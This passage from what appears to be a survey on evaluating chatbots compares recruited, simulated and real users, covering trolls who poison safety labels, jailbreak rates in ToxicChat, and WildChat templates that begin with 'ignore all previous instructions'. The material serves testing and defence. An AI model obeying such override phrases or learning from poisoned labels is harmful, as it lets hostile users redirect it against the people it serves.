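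Visitors in adversarial conversations gave a thumbs-down to about 1.6% of the chatbot's messages, compared with 2.4% in standard conversations, even though the chatbot did worse in the adversarial ones. Choosing test inputs from messages that got a thumbs-down would therefore under-represent these visitors.

The safety filter appeared to do much worse on the public's conversations than on the four earlier collections Meta had trained it on, three of which came from crowdworkers. It scored between 80 and 94 on those collections and 51 on data from the public site. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe messages that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

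Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between crowdworkers and the public, but they also point out that the filter had already been running on the site. Any unsafe chatbot messages that reached visitors were ones it had missed, so it would score badly on them regardless of who was talking to the chatbot.

### Helpers and trolls

Some visitors were persistently hostile. Shuster and colleagues found that people who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more, and called this group "trolls".

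A small panel can miss such people completely. If 2% of users are trolls, even a randomly chosen panel of 39 people has a 45% chance of containing none. Because trolls persist, a thousand hostile messages may also come from only a few people, which makes them less informative than a thousand from different people.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this persistence to separate trolls from "helpers", who take part in good faith. One method scored each message alone, and another combined that score with the average score of the same person's other messages. "You're a genius" could be a compliment, but it probably isn't one if the sender's other nine messages are insults. On 527 messages from the BlenderBot site, the second method was better at finding those that crowdworkers had marked as poor.

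The test covered only 81 conversations. The crowdworkers had also answered a broad question, "Is the last message a good response?", and the answer could be "no" for a confused visitor as easily as for a malicious one. The result is therefore better evidence that bad messages cluster by person than that anyone can detect ill intent.

In more detailed trials, Ju and colleagues simulated trolls by giving false safety labels to some messages that crowdworkers had written, as a troll might do to mislead a system that learns from its users. When half of the contributors were trolls who mislabelled 80% of their messages, a classifier trained on all the data had an error rate of 31%. Judging each message separately reduced this to 19% at best, and also taking the contributor into account reduced it to 12%.

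No method helped against trolls who sent only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) adds that the approach relies on helpers agreeing with one another, so a large, coordinated group of trolls could overwhelm it.

Ju and colleagues wanted to stop trolls from teaching a chatbot bad behavior, so ignoring the trolls made sense. Someone building an evaluation set could use the same methods to find hostile users in a deployment log and check that the set represents them.

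### Studies of recent language models

Few studies directly compare recruited and real users of today's language models. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 each lack a recruited group, a group of real users, or a measure of failure.

AMIE, Google's experimental system for interviewing patients about their symptoms, had done well in earlier tests with actors playing patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it with 100 real patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). A doctor watched every conversation to stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments.

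These results are encouraging, but they do not measure the gap between actors and patients, because the study had no actors and AMIE was running on newer models than before. The patients were also a selected group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, but participants needed English as their primary language, an account on the clinic's website and a computer rather than just a phone. People who were pregnant or wanted help with their mental health could not take part. Participants received $25, later raised to $50, and shared their screens with the supervising doctor. They were younger than the clinic's urgent care patients as a whole.

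Brodeur and colleagues also excluded two people partway through their conversations because they turned out to want to discuss an excluded subject instead of the complaint on record. Patients in ordinary clinics also bring up concerns that differ from their recorded complaint, and a system in general use would have to handle this. Even for patients like the 100 who finished, observing no stops is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

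Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied both real and recruited users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used nearly the same automatic classifiers to detect emotional signs, such as loneliness or dependence, in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations from real users and 31,857 from a trial with 981 recruited participants. In both groups, most people used the chatbot in a fairly neutral way, and a small number of heavy users had frequent emotional conversations.

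Recruitment evidently does not always remove the tail. The trial lasted 28 days, which may have given people time to form habits that a half-hour test would not reveal. However, Phang and colleagues measured emotional signs rather than failures. The rates in the two groups are also hard to compare, because the classifiers examined whole conversations from the public but individual messages from the trial.

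Some studies call people "real users" only to distinguish them from language models simulating users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), for example, recruited most of its human participants through Prolific and gave them tasks to complete.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A well-controlled experiment would give recruited and real users the same version of a model, with the same instructions, tools, interface and safety filters, during the same weeks. Graders would not know which group a conversation came from, and would apply the same rule to abandoned conversations in both groups. Ai and colleagues used the same version of Let's Go for both groups, but the callers also differed in their telephones, surroundings and journeys.

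Even with these controls, the experiment would mix two effects. Different people take part in a test, and the same people behave differently once they are in one. A company with a deployed assistant could separate the effects by inviting a random sample of its users to a test. As far as its privacy rules allowed, it would then compare three sets of conversations:

- ordinary conversations from everyone it invited
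- earlier ordinary conversations from those who accepted
- test conversations from those who accepted

Suppose a rail assistant failed in 2.5% of the first set, 2.0% of the second and 1.1% of the third. The 0.5-point drop from the first set to the second would come from who volunteered, and the 0.9-point drop from the second to the third would come from how the test changed the volunteers' requests and behaviour. Recruiting a wider range of people could correct only the first drop.

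The company could then investigate the larger one by changing one condition at a time. It might ask half of the volunteers to plan a journey they needed to make and the other half to plan an invented one, or ask half to use a phone while travelling and the other half a computer at home.

The experiment would also have to control recruited users' use of language models. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports very heavy use among survey respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but none on Prolific when the researchers asked people to avoid AI. If only the recruited group pasted in model-written requests, the experiment would partly be comparing human writing with model writing. The experimenters would need to ask every recruited user to avoid AI and check whether they complied.

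Finally, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2.5% and 1.1%, the experiment would need about 1,400 graded conversations from each group, and more if the same people supplied several. Ai and colleagues could detect a gap with only 302 calls because Let's Go failed so often.

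## Whether simulated users can stand in for difficult people

Finding and paying 1,400 people for every version of a system is slow and expensive, so many testers instead use simulated users, which are language models that play the person's part in the conversation. A simulated user costs much less than a recruited one and can repeat the same task with every system. Testers can also tell it to be rude or confused, which would be useful if it then behaved like a real rude or confused person.

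### How a simulated user works

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each run works as follows:

1. A written instruction describes a customer and what they want. For example, the customer may want to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and the instruction specifies what to do if none is in stock.
2. A language model reads the instruction and writes the customer's messages, one at a time, until it ends the conversation.
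3. The agent, also a language model, replies without seeing the instruction. It must follow the company's policies, and uses tools to look up or change records in a database.
4. A program compares the final state of the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. The agent succeeds only if they match.

A model playing a customer tends to be easy to serve, because it has a complete, clear description of what the customer wants and has been trained to be helpful. A real customer may have misplaced the order number and be unsure what to ask for.

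### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated user with people and left the rest unchanged. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

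The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. That maximum comes from 31 results, but the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Treating the 495 human conversations as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 68% for the success rate with people, so chance does not explain the gap between people and the easiest simulators.

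Simulated customers were wordier and more polite than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Words such as "please" or "sorry" appeared in 49.0% of its messages and 15.3% of people's. In one task, when the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns in all to arrange a return. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, added that it had no order number, and finished in three turns.

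*Lost in Simulation*, a study by Seshadri and colleagues from about the same time, found errors in both directions. They gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent failed in all five simulated runs to those it completed in all five. The agent's success rate with simulated users was thus 50% by design, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

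Those averages are close because larger errors partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks that had failed in every simulated run, but with only 39.0% on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of the first error may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks that failed in every simulated run probably failed by chance. This does not explain the error on the tasks with a 60% simulated success rate.

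The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rate of 50% was about right for the first group and almost 11 points too high for the second. These participants wrote differently from the simulator, but they were not hostile or bizarre.

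Seshadri and colleagues read 90 failed conversations, 45 with people and 45 with simulators. They traced 62.2% of the failures with people mainly to the user, often because of an ambiguous request or a misunderstanding, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulators. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it handle unclear requests.

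### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarised how closely each simulator resembled people in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. It is the average of six parts:

- **communication style**, such as politeness and the length of messages
- **information pattern**, or how much detail the user gives and how early
- **clarification**, which covers questions, expressions of doubt and pushback
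- **error reaction**, which covers emotion, accusations and changes of plan
- **outcome calibration**, or how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people on tasks of similar difficulty
- **evaluation**, or how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings

Each of the first four parts is an average over several behaviours. For each behaviour,

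score = 100 × 2 × the smaller of the two figures ÷ (simulator's figure + people's figure)

GPT-4o scores 48 for polite messages (49.0% against 15.3%) and 7 for short ones (1.0% against 29.0%). On the overall index, groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2.

A simulator can score high on the index but still give the wrong success rate, because only one of the index's six parts measures success rates. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rates differed from people's by an average of 11.9 percentage points across the levels of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 61.9, but its average error was 8.6 points, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. The error-reaction part is also rough, because it counts emotional and accusatory words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has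 just made a mistake.

Four of the 31 simulators were models trained specifically to imitate people, and all four gave success rates below the human baseline. Zhou and colleagues think this was because they were bad at following the task instructions, not because they were realistically difficult. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

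*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, gives the more favourable reading. It describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained user models on real conversations and found that assistants did substantially worse with them, and it concludes that cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses. Both explanations may be right, since Naous and colleagues used coding and mathematics problems, which require less role-play than returning an air purifier. A low success rate alone doesn't show whether a simulator is behaving like a realistic customer or has stopped following its assigned goal.

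Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a simulator more human by changing its prompt. They told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this version with the standard one on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | "Human" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
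| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Average error in success rates, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | **70.9** | **64.6** |

The new prompt made the simulator less polite but no angrier, and twice as uncertain as people. The simulator's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its success rates became less accurate. This was one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better one may exist, but testers can't assume a simulator behaves like a difficult person just because they told it to.

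### Comparisons with people who had a real need

The people in these τ-bench studies were also playing roles. They were paid to follow written instructions, which may be why they expressed emotion in so few messages.

Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to filter out conversations with poor role-play, judged partly on whether the participant had made a reasonable effort. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. The filter may therefore have removed some careless users from the human baseline. The gap of up to 14 points is between simulators and recruited users, and the study did not measure the gap between simulators and real customers, who may be harder to serve.

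Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated customers with real people who were deciding whether to spend their own money. The data came from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 led to a payment. At up to three points in each conversation tested, Chen had a language model read the conversation up to that point and write the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages.

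The simulator closely matched the customers who eventually paid, but made the others seem too interested. Non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of real messages but only 13.5% of simulated ones, and they seemed to be weighing up the purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error by about four-fifths, but mostly by making buyers seem too reluctant. The difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

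Chen could compare messages only where the customer had written one, so these figures leave out customers who stopped replying. Passengers also give up on a rail assistant, and a simulator that always continues until its task is done cannot show how often.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users of general chatbots with real users in WildChat. Each simulator received a summary of what a real user had wanted, then held its own conversation with an assistant. A language model described how every real and simulated user had behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups.

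Mehri and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 again means no difference, to measure how differently real and simulated users were spread across these groups. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 in coding conversations and 0.020 in writing conversations. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 in coding and 0.411 in writing. The closest in writing was UserLM-8B, which was trained on WildChat. Simulators resembled people fairly closely in what they asked for and what background they gave, but much less in tone and in how they responded from turn to turn.

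Part of this gap may come from differences between the assistants. The real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a newer model, Qwen3.5, and people write differently when they get different answers. WildChat's users are also a selected group. Even so, the gap was about nine times as large as the difference between real users for coding, and about 20 times as large for writing.

Training can make a simulator sound human. In *TRACER* (2026), people saw pairs of conversations and had to pick the one with a real user. They were right more than 98% of the time when the user in the other conversation was a general-purpose model, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was a model trained to simulate users. But this kind of test doesn't measure whether an agent fails as often with the simulator as with people.

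### Simulators built to be uncooperative

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built difficult behaviour into the simulator's program instead of relying on a prompt. Their simulated users asked for services the agent could not provide, went off topic, lost patience or sent incomplete messages. For example, the program might cut a message off at "I want to res" or add an outburst after the agent reported a failure. The table gives five agents' percentage success rates on τ-bench.

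| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Off the subject | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Users who wandered off the subject lowered agents' success rates the most. Impatience and incomplete messages made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini, and Qwen3-30B did slightly better with incomplete messages than with complete ones. GPT-4.1 mini did worse when users combined two behaviours, and succeeded only 33.8% of the time with users who were both impatient and off the subject. The order of the five agents was the same in every column, which suggests that difficult users may not change a ranking when the agents'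 scores are far apart.

These simulated users were still more helpful than many real ones. Shim and colleagues discarded and reran any conversation in which the user had not eventually supplied everything the agent needed, so that every failure would be the agent's. If the program cut a message short, the simulator later sent the missing part, whereas a real passenger may never mention that the ticket is for a child. The evidence of realism is also limited. In about 70% of comparisons, nine people preferred these conversations to those of a simulator that relied only on a prompt, but they did not compare either with conversations involving real customers.

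In *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of support agents for online shops, vagueness in simulated users lowered the agent's success rate more than anger did. The agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with users who were calm, patient and clear, and 40.0% of the time with users who were angry, impatient and vague. Making the users only angry lowered the rate by 3.3 points, while making them only vague lowered it by 13.3. The researchers picked 20 tasks on which the user's manner made a large difference, so the drop on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

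These simulations are all stress tests. In *AgentWorld* (2026), for instance, testers choose how disagreeable a simulated population is on average, and the program generates hundreds of users around that average. The failure rate depends on that choice, so it doesn't measure how common failures are with real users.

Even impatience can be hard to simulate accurately. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from simulated users when to ask clarifying questions. The training carried over to real people, but they answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulation's rule for impatience did not cover. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, and suggest building this into future simulations.

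### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots alone, with people and with simulated patients. Their Oxford-led study recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible medical conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Most consulted a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

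| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient consulting a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person consulting a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and were worse at naming conditions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the chatbot needed. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but people often left it out of their answer. The participants were cooperative, paid volunteers, but the task still went wrong because they didn't know which symptoms mattered or which suggestion to believe.

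Simulated patients reproduced more than half of the drop seen with real people in naming conditions, but none of the drop in choosing a level of care. The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues plotted people's scores on each scenario against the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when the simulated score rose by ten points, people's scores rose by ten too. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, they were all zero or slightly negative. Each slope rests on only ten scenarios, so the exact values are uncertain.

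The study tested chatbots from 2024 and used one model with one fairly simple prompt to play all the simulated patients. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing symptoms, and better simulators may vary more. The participants were imagining their symptoms, so the study does not show how frightened or ill people would have done.

### Checking a simulator against people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents and having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. This set should cover every subject area and include both easy and hard tasks. Testers should then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators, and whether the main conclusions hold. The two τ-bench studies could not do this because each had people use only one agent.

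Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for trusting a simulator's ranking of assistants, in *SimulatorArena*. They paid 107 crowdworkers to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, solving a mathematics problem or writing a document in each, and to rate the assistants afterwards. They then repeated the tasks with simulated users and had a language model rate the assistants. When the simulators had a plain prompt, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulator had a profile of a real participant, including habits such as message length. The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as the human ones.

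These correlations are high enough to help identify weak assistants, but they are weaker evidence that simulated users can rank assistants of similar quality. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 averages, one for each assistant at each level of difficulty or for each type of document, so part of the agreement on mathematics may only reflect low ratings on hard problems. For documents, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones.

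A lifelike user simulator can still rank agents incorrectly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, built ten faults into simulated users, such as accepting broken work or excusing one particular agent's mistakes. Measures they adapted from the User-Sim Index study detected none of the faults. Three other sets of measures detected five or six, but all missed the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking.

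They then designed new measures that detected all ten faults, and used them to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people and agents worked together on projects such as web apps and games. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* best reproduced the reference ranking of the agents, but a different one behaved most like the real users. A tester who wants to choose between agents therefore has to check how well a simulator reproduces the ranking, as well as how closely it behaves like real users.

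The check needs enough people to be informative. If two agents succeed 80% and 70% of the time with people, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 290 conversations for each agent. If the rates are 75% and 70%, it takes about 1,250. A smaller check may not show which of two close agents is better, in which case the tester should report their order as undecided. Subtracting the average gap between simulators and people from every score leaves the agents in the same order, so it will not correct a wrong ranking and would not have done so in the 2010 Spoken Dialog Challenge.

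If a rail company checks its simulator against paid role-players, it learns only whether the simulator can replace those role-players. To find out whether the simulator's ranking of assistant versions holds for passengers who are late, angry or confused, the company has to include some of them in the check. It could, for example, randomly assign a small share of live conversations to each version.

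## Comparing an evaluation set with public chat logs

A rail company that has not yet launched its assistant has no live conversations to compare with its evaluation set. It can instead use public chat logs, which are real people's conversations with chatbots, released by researchers. The comparison may show that the evaluation set has almost no insults or half-finished requests. But the people in public logs selected themselves too, so testers need to know how those logs differ from the traffic they expect.

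### How conversations entered the logs

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that people held on a research website between April and August 2023. The site was free and did not require registration (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023). Visitors could talk to a single model, compare two anonymous ones in Chatbot Arena, or compare two of their choice. They agreed to publication by accepting the site's terms. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations containing personal details, but deliberately kept unsafe, repetitive and low-quality ones. They describe most visitors as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

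WildChat's users reached ChatGPT through a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Conversations in the first release end in May 2024, and those in a later release, WildChat-4.8M, run to the end of July 2025. Despite its name, the standard public version of WildChat-4.8M has 3.2 million conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that this version leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full collection. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how WildChat's users write stories, reports that some people have also asked for their conversations to be deleted.

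ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to publish with a browser extension. A newer collection, ShareChat, contains publicly shared conversations from five chatbots. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a version with 129,584 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. People probably share exchanges that impressed, amused or annoyed them, and rarely share routine ones, such as a question about a train time. These collections are useful for finding examples, but not for measuring how common any kind of input is.

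### Hostile input in the logs

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 5.4% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The corresponding figure for WildChat-4.8M is about 33%, judging by how many conversations the public version omits. This gap is not a reliable measure of how hostile the users were, because a toxicity detector may flag an erotic story requested by someone with no wish to abuse or trick the chatbot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of the English conversations in the first WildChat release involved fiction, some of it erotic, and that a small group of heavy users dominated this activity.

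Early detectors also missed most of the toxic messages sent to chatbots. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled opening messages from two weeks of traffic on the Vicuna demo, one of the sources of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed noisy and uninformative messages, used an automatic tool to set aside those that were almost certainly harmless, and labelled the rest themselves. Of the 10,166 messages in the final set, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

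The OpenAI moderation tool of the time caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective, another widely used tool, caught 2.7%. Most training data for such detectors came from social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look friendly. A small model trained on half of the messages caught 68.7% of the toxic ones in the other half.

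Most of the messages each older tool flagged were toxic, so a tester who checked only flagged messages would not have seen the toxic ones the tools missed. At those rates, OpenAI's tool would have flagged about 1% of the messages in a log where people judged 7.1% to be toxic.

These results are now more than three years old, but a newer study of LMSYS-Chat-1M suggests that it is still hard to decide what a detector should count. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) applied two detectors to 777,453 English conversations: a list of phrases typical of insults, threats and jailbreaks, and the moderation labels that came with the data. Only 10% of the messages that matched the phrase list were also labelled as harassment or hate. The phrase list misses politely worded toxic requests, and the moderation tool does not distinguish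 between insulting the chatbot and asking it for an insulting joke.

Between them, the two detectors flagged 4.96% of users' messages. A language model checked samples of the flagged messages and judged that most were not aimed at the assistant. Zeng and colleagues then corrected a narrower set of flags, covering 3.00% of messages, for false alarms. They estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant, with a 95% interval of 0.82% to 0.99%. The interval doesn't account for missed cases, and the researchers found four such cases among 29 messages that neither detector had flagged.

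The share of conversations containing a harassing message from the user also varied by model, from 0.54% to 7.21%. The models differed much more in the first messages people sent them than in later ones, so most of the variation came from who used each model, or from what people thought it would tolerate, rather than from its replies. A rail company cannot simply copy a share of hostile messages from this log, because an assistant that sells tickets will attract different people.

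Jailbreaks were concentrated in first messages, while insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. An evaluation set made only of opening messages will therefore have too few insults, whoever writes it.

### Bizarre and careless input in the logs

Computer programs sent many of the strangest inputs in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found 774 templates, which they defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. These templates account for 39% of the public version of WildChat-4.8M. The most common one, found in 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) suggests that somebody was using the free service to run an online agent.

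Bulk traffic can also resemble attacks. Three of the ten most common templates tell the model to ignore all previous instructions, a phrase typical of jailbreaks, and then ask for something harmless, such as a description of a film or a summary of a job advertisement. A detector that relied on the phrase would count all of the nearly 73,000 conversations that use these templates, or 2.3% of the public version, as attacks.

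Other odd inputs came from very persistent people. One user in Gupta and colleagues' study held more than 30 conversations about the same story, in which a news editor and a journalist travel back to the 1990s. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes another user who generated so much text about four video game characters that the researchers removed every conversation mentioning them. The researchers also removed conversations in which people had apparently pasted earlier exchanges into their first message to get around the site's limits. A recruited user would probably not think of any of this, but one person may send thousands of such messages.

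Researchers have measured careless input much less. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat contains ambiguous requests and messages that switch between languages, but does not report how common they are. Some conversations also contain only a greeting. When Hicke and Tomlinson asked a language model whether each conversation had completed the user's task, many of those it marked as incomplete had no task, because the user had typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson also labelled 300 conversations themselves and agreed on only 62%. They disagreed mainly because they treated conversations without a task differently.

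Summaries of a chat log can leave out very short messages. Before mapping the topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues dropped every message of fewer than 32 characters, which is reasonable for finding topics but removes messages such as "hi" and "refund???".

Conversation length is a poor proxy for carelessness. The average conversation has 2.0 exchanges (one user message and one reply each) in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.7 in the full WildChat-4.8M. Some users may have stopped early because they were hasty or confused, but others may have wanted a single translation and received it, and some short conversations may come from a program that sent each message as a new conversation.

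### Making the comparison

Published figures use different definitions, so testers have to label both sets themselves:

1. **Match the units.** Compare opening messages with opening messages, or whole conversations with whole conversations, in the same languages. Remove bulk traffic from the log unless the finished system will also receive it.
2. **Draw a random sample from each set.** Note how many different people the messages came from.
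3. **Label both samples with one scheme.** Mix them together so that the labellers don't know which set a message came from. Decide in advance how to label a message that is both careless and hostile.
4. **Check the labels.** Have people review some flagged and some unflagged messages from each set.
5. **Compare the share of each type**, with an interval for each share.
6. **Measure the overall difference**, then inspect the tail separately.

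The labeling scheme must specify whether a label applies to the user's message or to the whole exchange. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined ToxicChat's labels and found disagreements caused by this ambiguity. When a chatbot refuses a jailbreak, for example, the user's message is hostile but the exchange as a whole is safe. To compare inputs, testers should label the user's message.

Even a fairly accurate automatic labeller can hide a large difference in how common a rare type of message is in two datasets. Suppose that 0.1% of messages in a recruited set and 3% in a log are hostile, and that the labeller catches 90% of hostile messages but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag about 2.1% of the recruited set and 4.6% of the log. The log's share of hostile messages is 30 times as large as the recruited set's, but its share of flagged messages is only about 2.2 times as large.

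#### Jensen–Shannon divergence

One measure of the overall difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Lv and colleagues and Mehri and colleagues used. Let *P* be a type's share in one set, *Q* its share in the other, and *M* the average of the two. Then

divergence = ½ × sum over types of *P* × log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ × sum over types of *Q* × log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*)

The formula multiplies each logarithm by the type's share, so rare types can add only a little to the sum, and a share of zero adds nothing. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

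This is a serious weakness when the rare types cause many of the failures. The table applies the formula to the rail example, in which 1% of ordinary inputs, 10% of careless ones and 30% of hostile ones lead to failure. It assumes that testers labelled 1,000 inputs from each set and found exactly the true shares. The last column gives the number of failures the recruited set misses per 100 inputs. The ranges are 95% intervals.

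| Type | Share of recruited set | Share of log | Divergence (bits) | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% (98.2–99.5%) | 90.0% (88.0–91.7%) | 0.002 | −0.09 |
| Careless | 0.9% (0.5–1.7%) | 7.0% (5.6–8.8%) | 0.019 | 0.61 |
| Hostile | 0.1% (0.02–0.6%) | 3.0% (2.1–4.3%) | 0.012 | 0.87 |
| All | | | **0.033** | **1.39** |

The two sets differ by 0.033 bits out of a possible 1, less than the 0.045 bits that Lv and colleagues reported when they checked their agent tasks against the original log. Yet the recruited set gives a failure rate of 1.11%, while the true rate is 2.5%. The problem is clear when the share of each input type is compared separately, because the two sets' intervals for careless and hostile inputs are far apart.

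The divergence also ranks the evaluation set's gaps in the wrong order of importance, because its formula doesn't include failure rates. Careless inputs contribute more to the divergence than hostile ones, but leaving out hostile inputs hides more failures.

A set with a larger divergence can still give the right failure rate. Suppose two sets have the same shares of careless and hostile inputs, but timetable questions make up 60% of the first and 30% of the second, while ticket questions make up 30% of the first and 60% of the second. If the assistant fails on 1% of each kind of question, the two sets give the same failure rate. Their divergence is 0.074 bits, more than twice that of the misleading set. Therefore, no cut-off for the divergence can guarantee that a set gives the right failure rate.

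The divergence also rises with the number of types, even if the sets differ only by chance. With 100 types and 1,000 inputs in each sample, two random samples from the same log typically differ by about 0.036 bits. Testers can find the right baseline by comparing two random samples from the log, much as Mehri and colleagues compared two groups of real users. They should also state the units, because the 0.033 bits in the example become 0.023 with natural logarithms and 0.18 in software that reports the square root.

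#### Inspecting the tail

To inspect the tail, testers read the hostile, bizarre and careless inputs from the log, sort them into narrower kinds, and look for each kind in the evaluation set. For example, the set may contain insults but no messages from users posing as a supervisor. However, a random sample of the log will miss some kinds. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the log has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

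### Whose conversations WildChat contains

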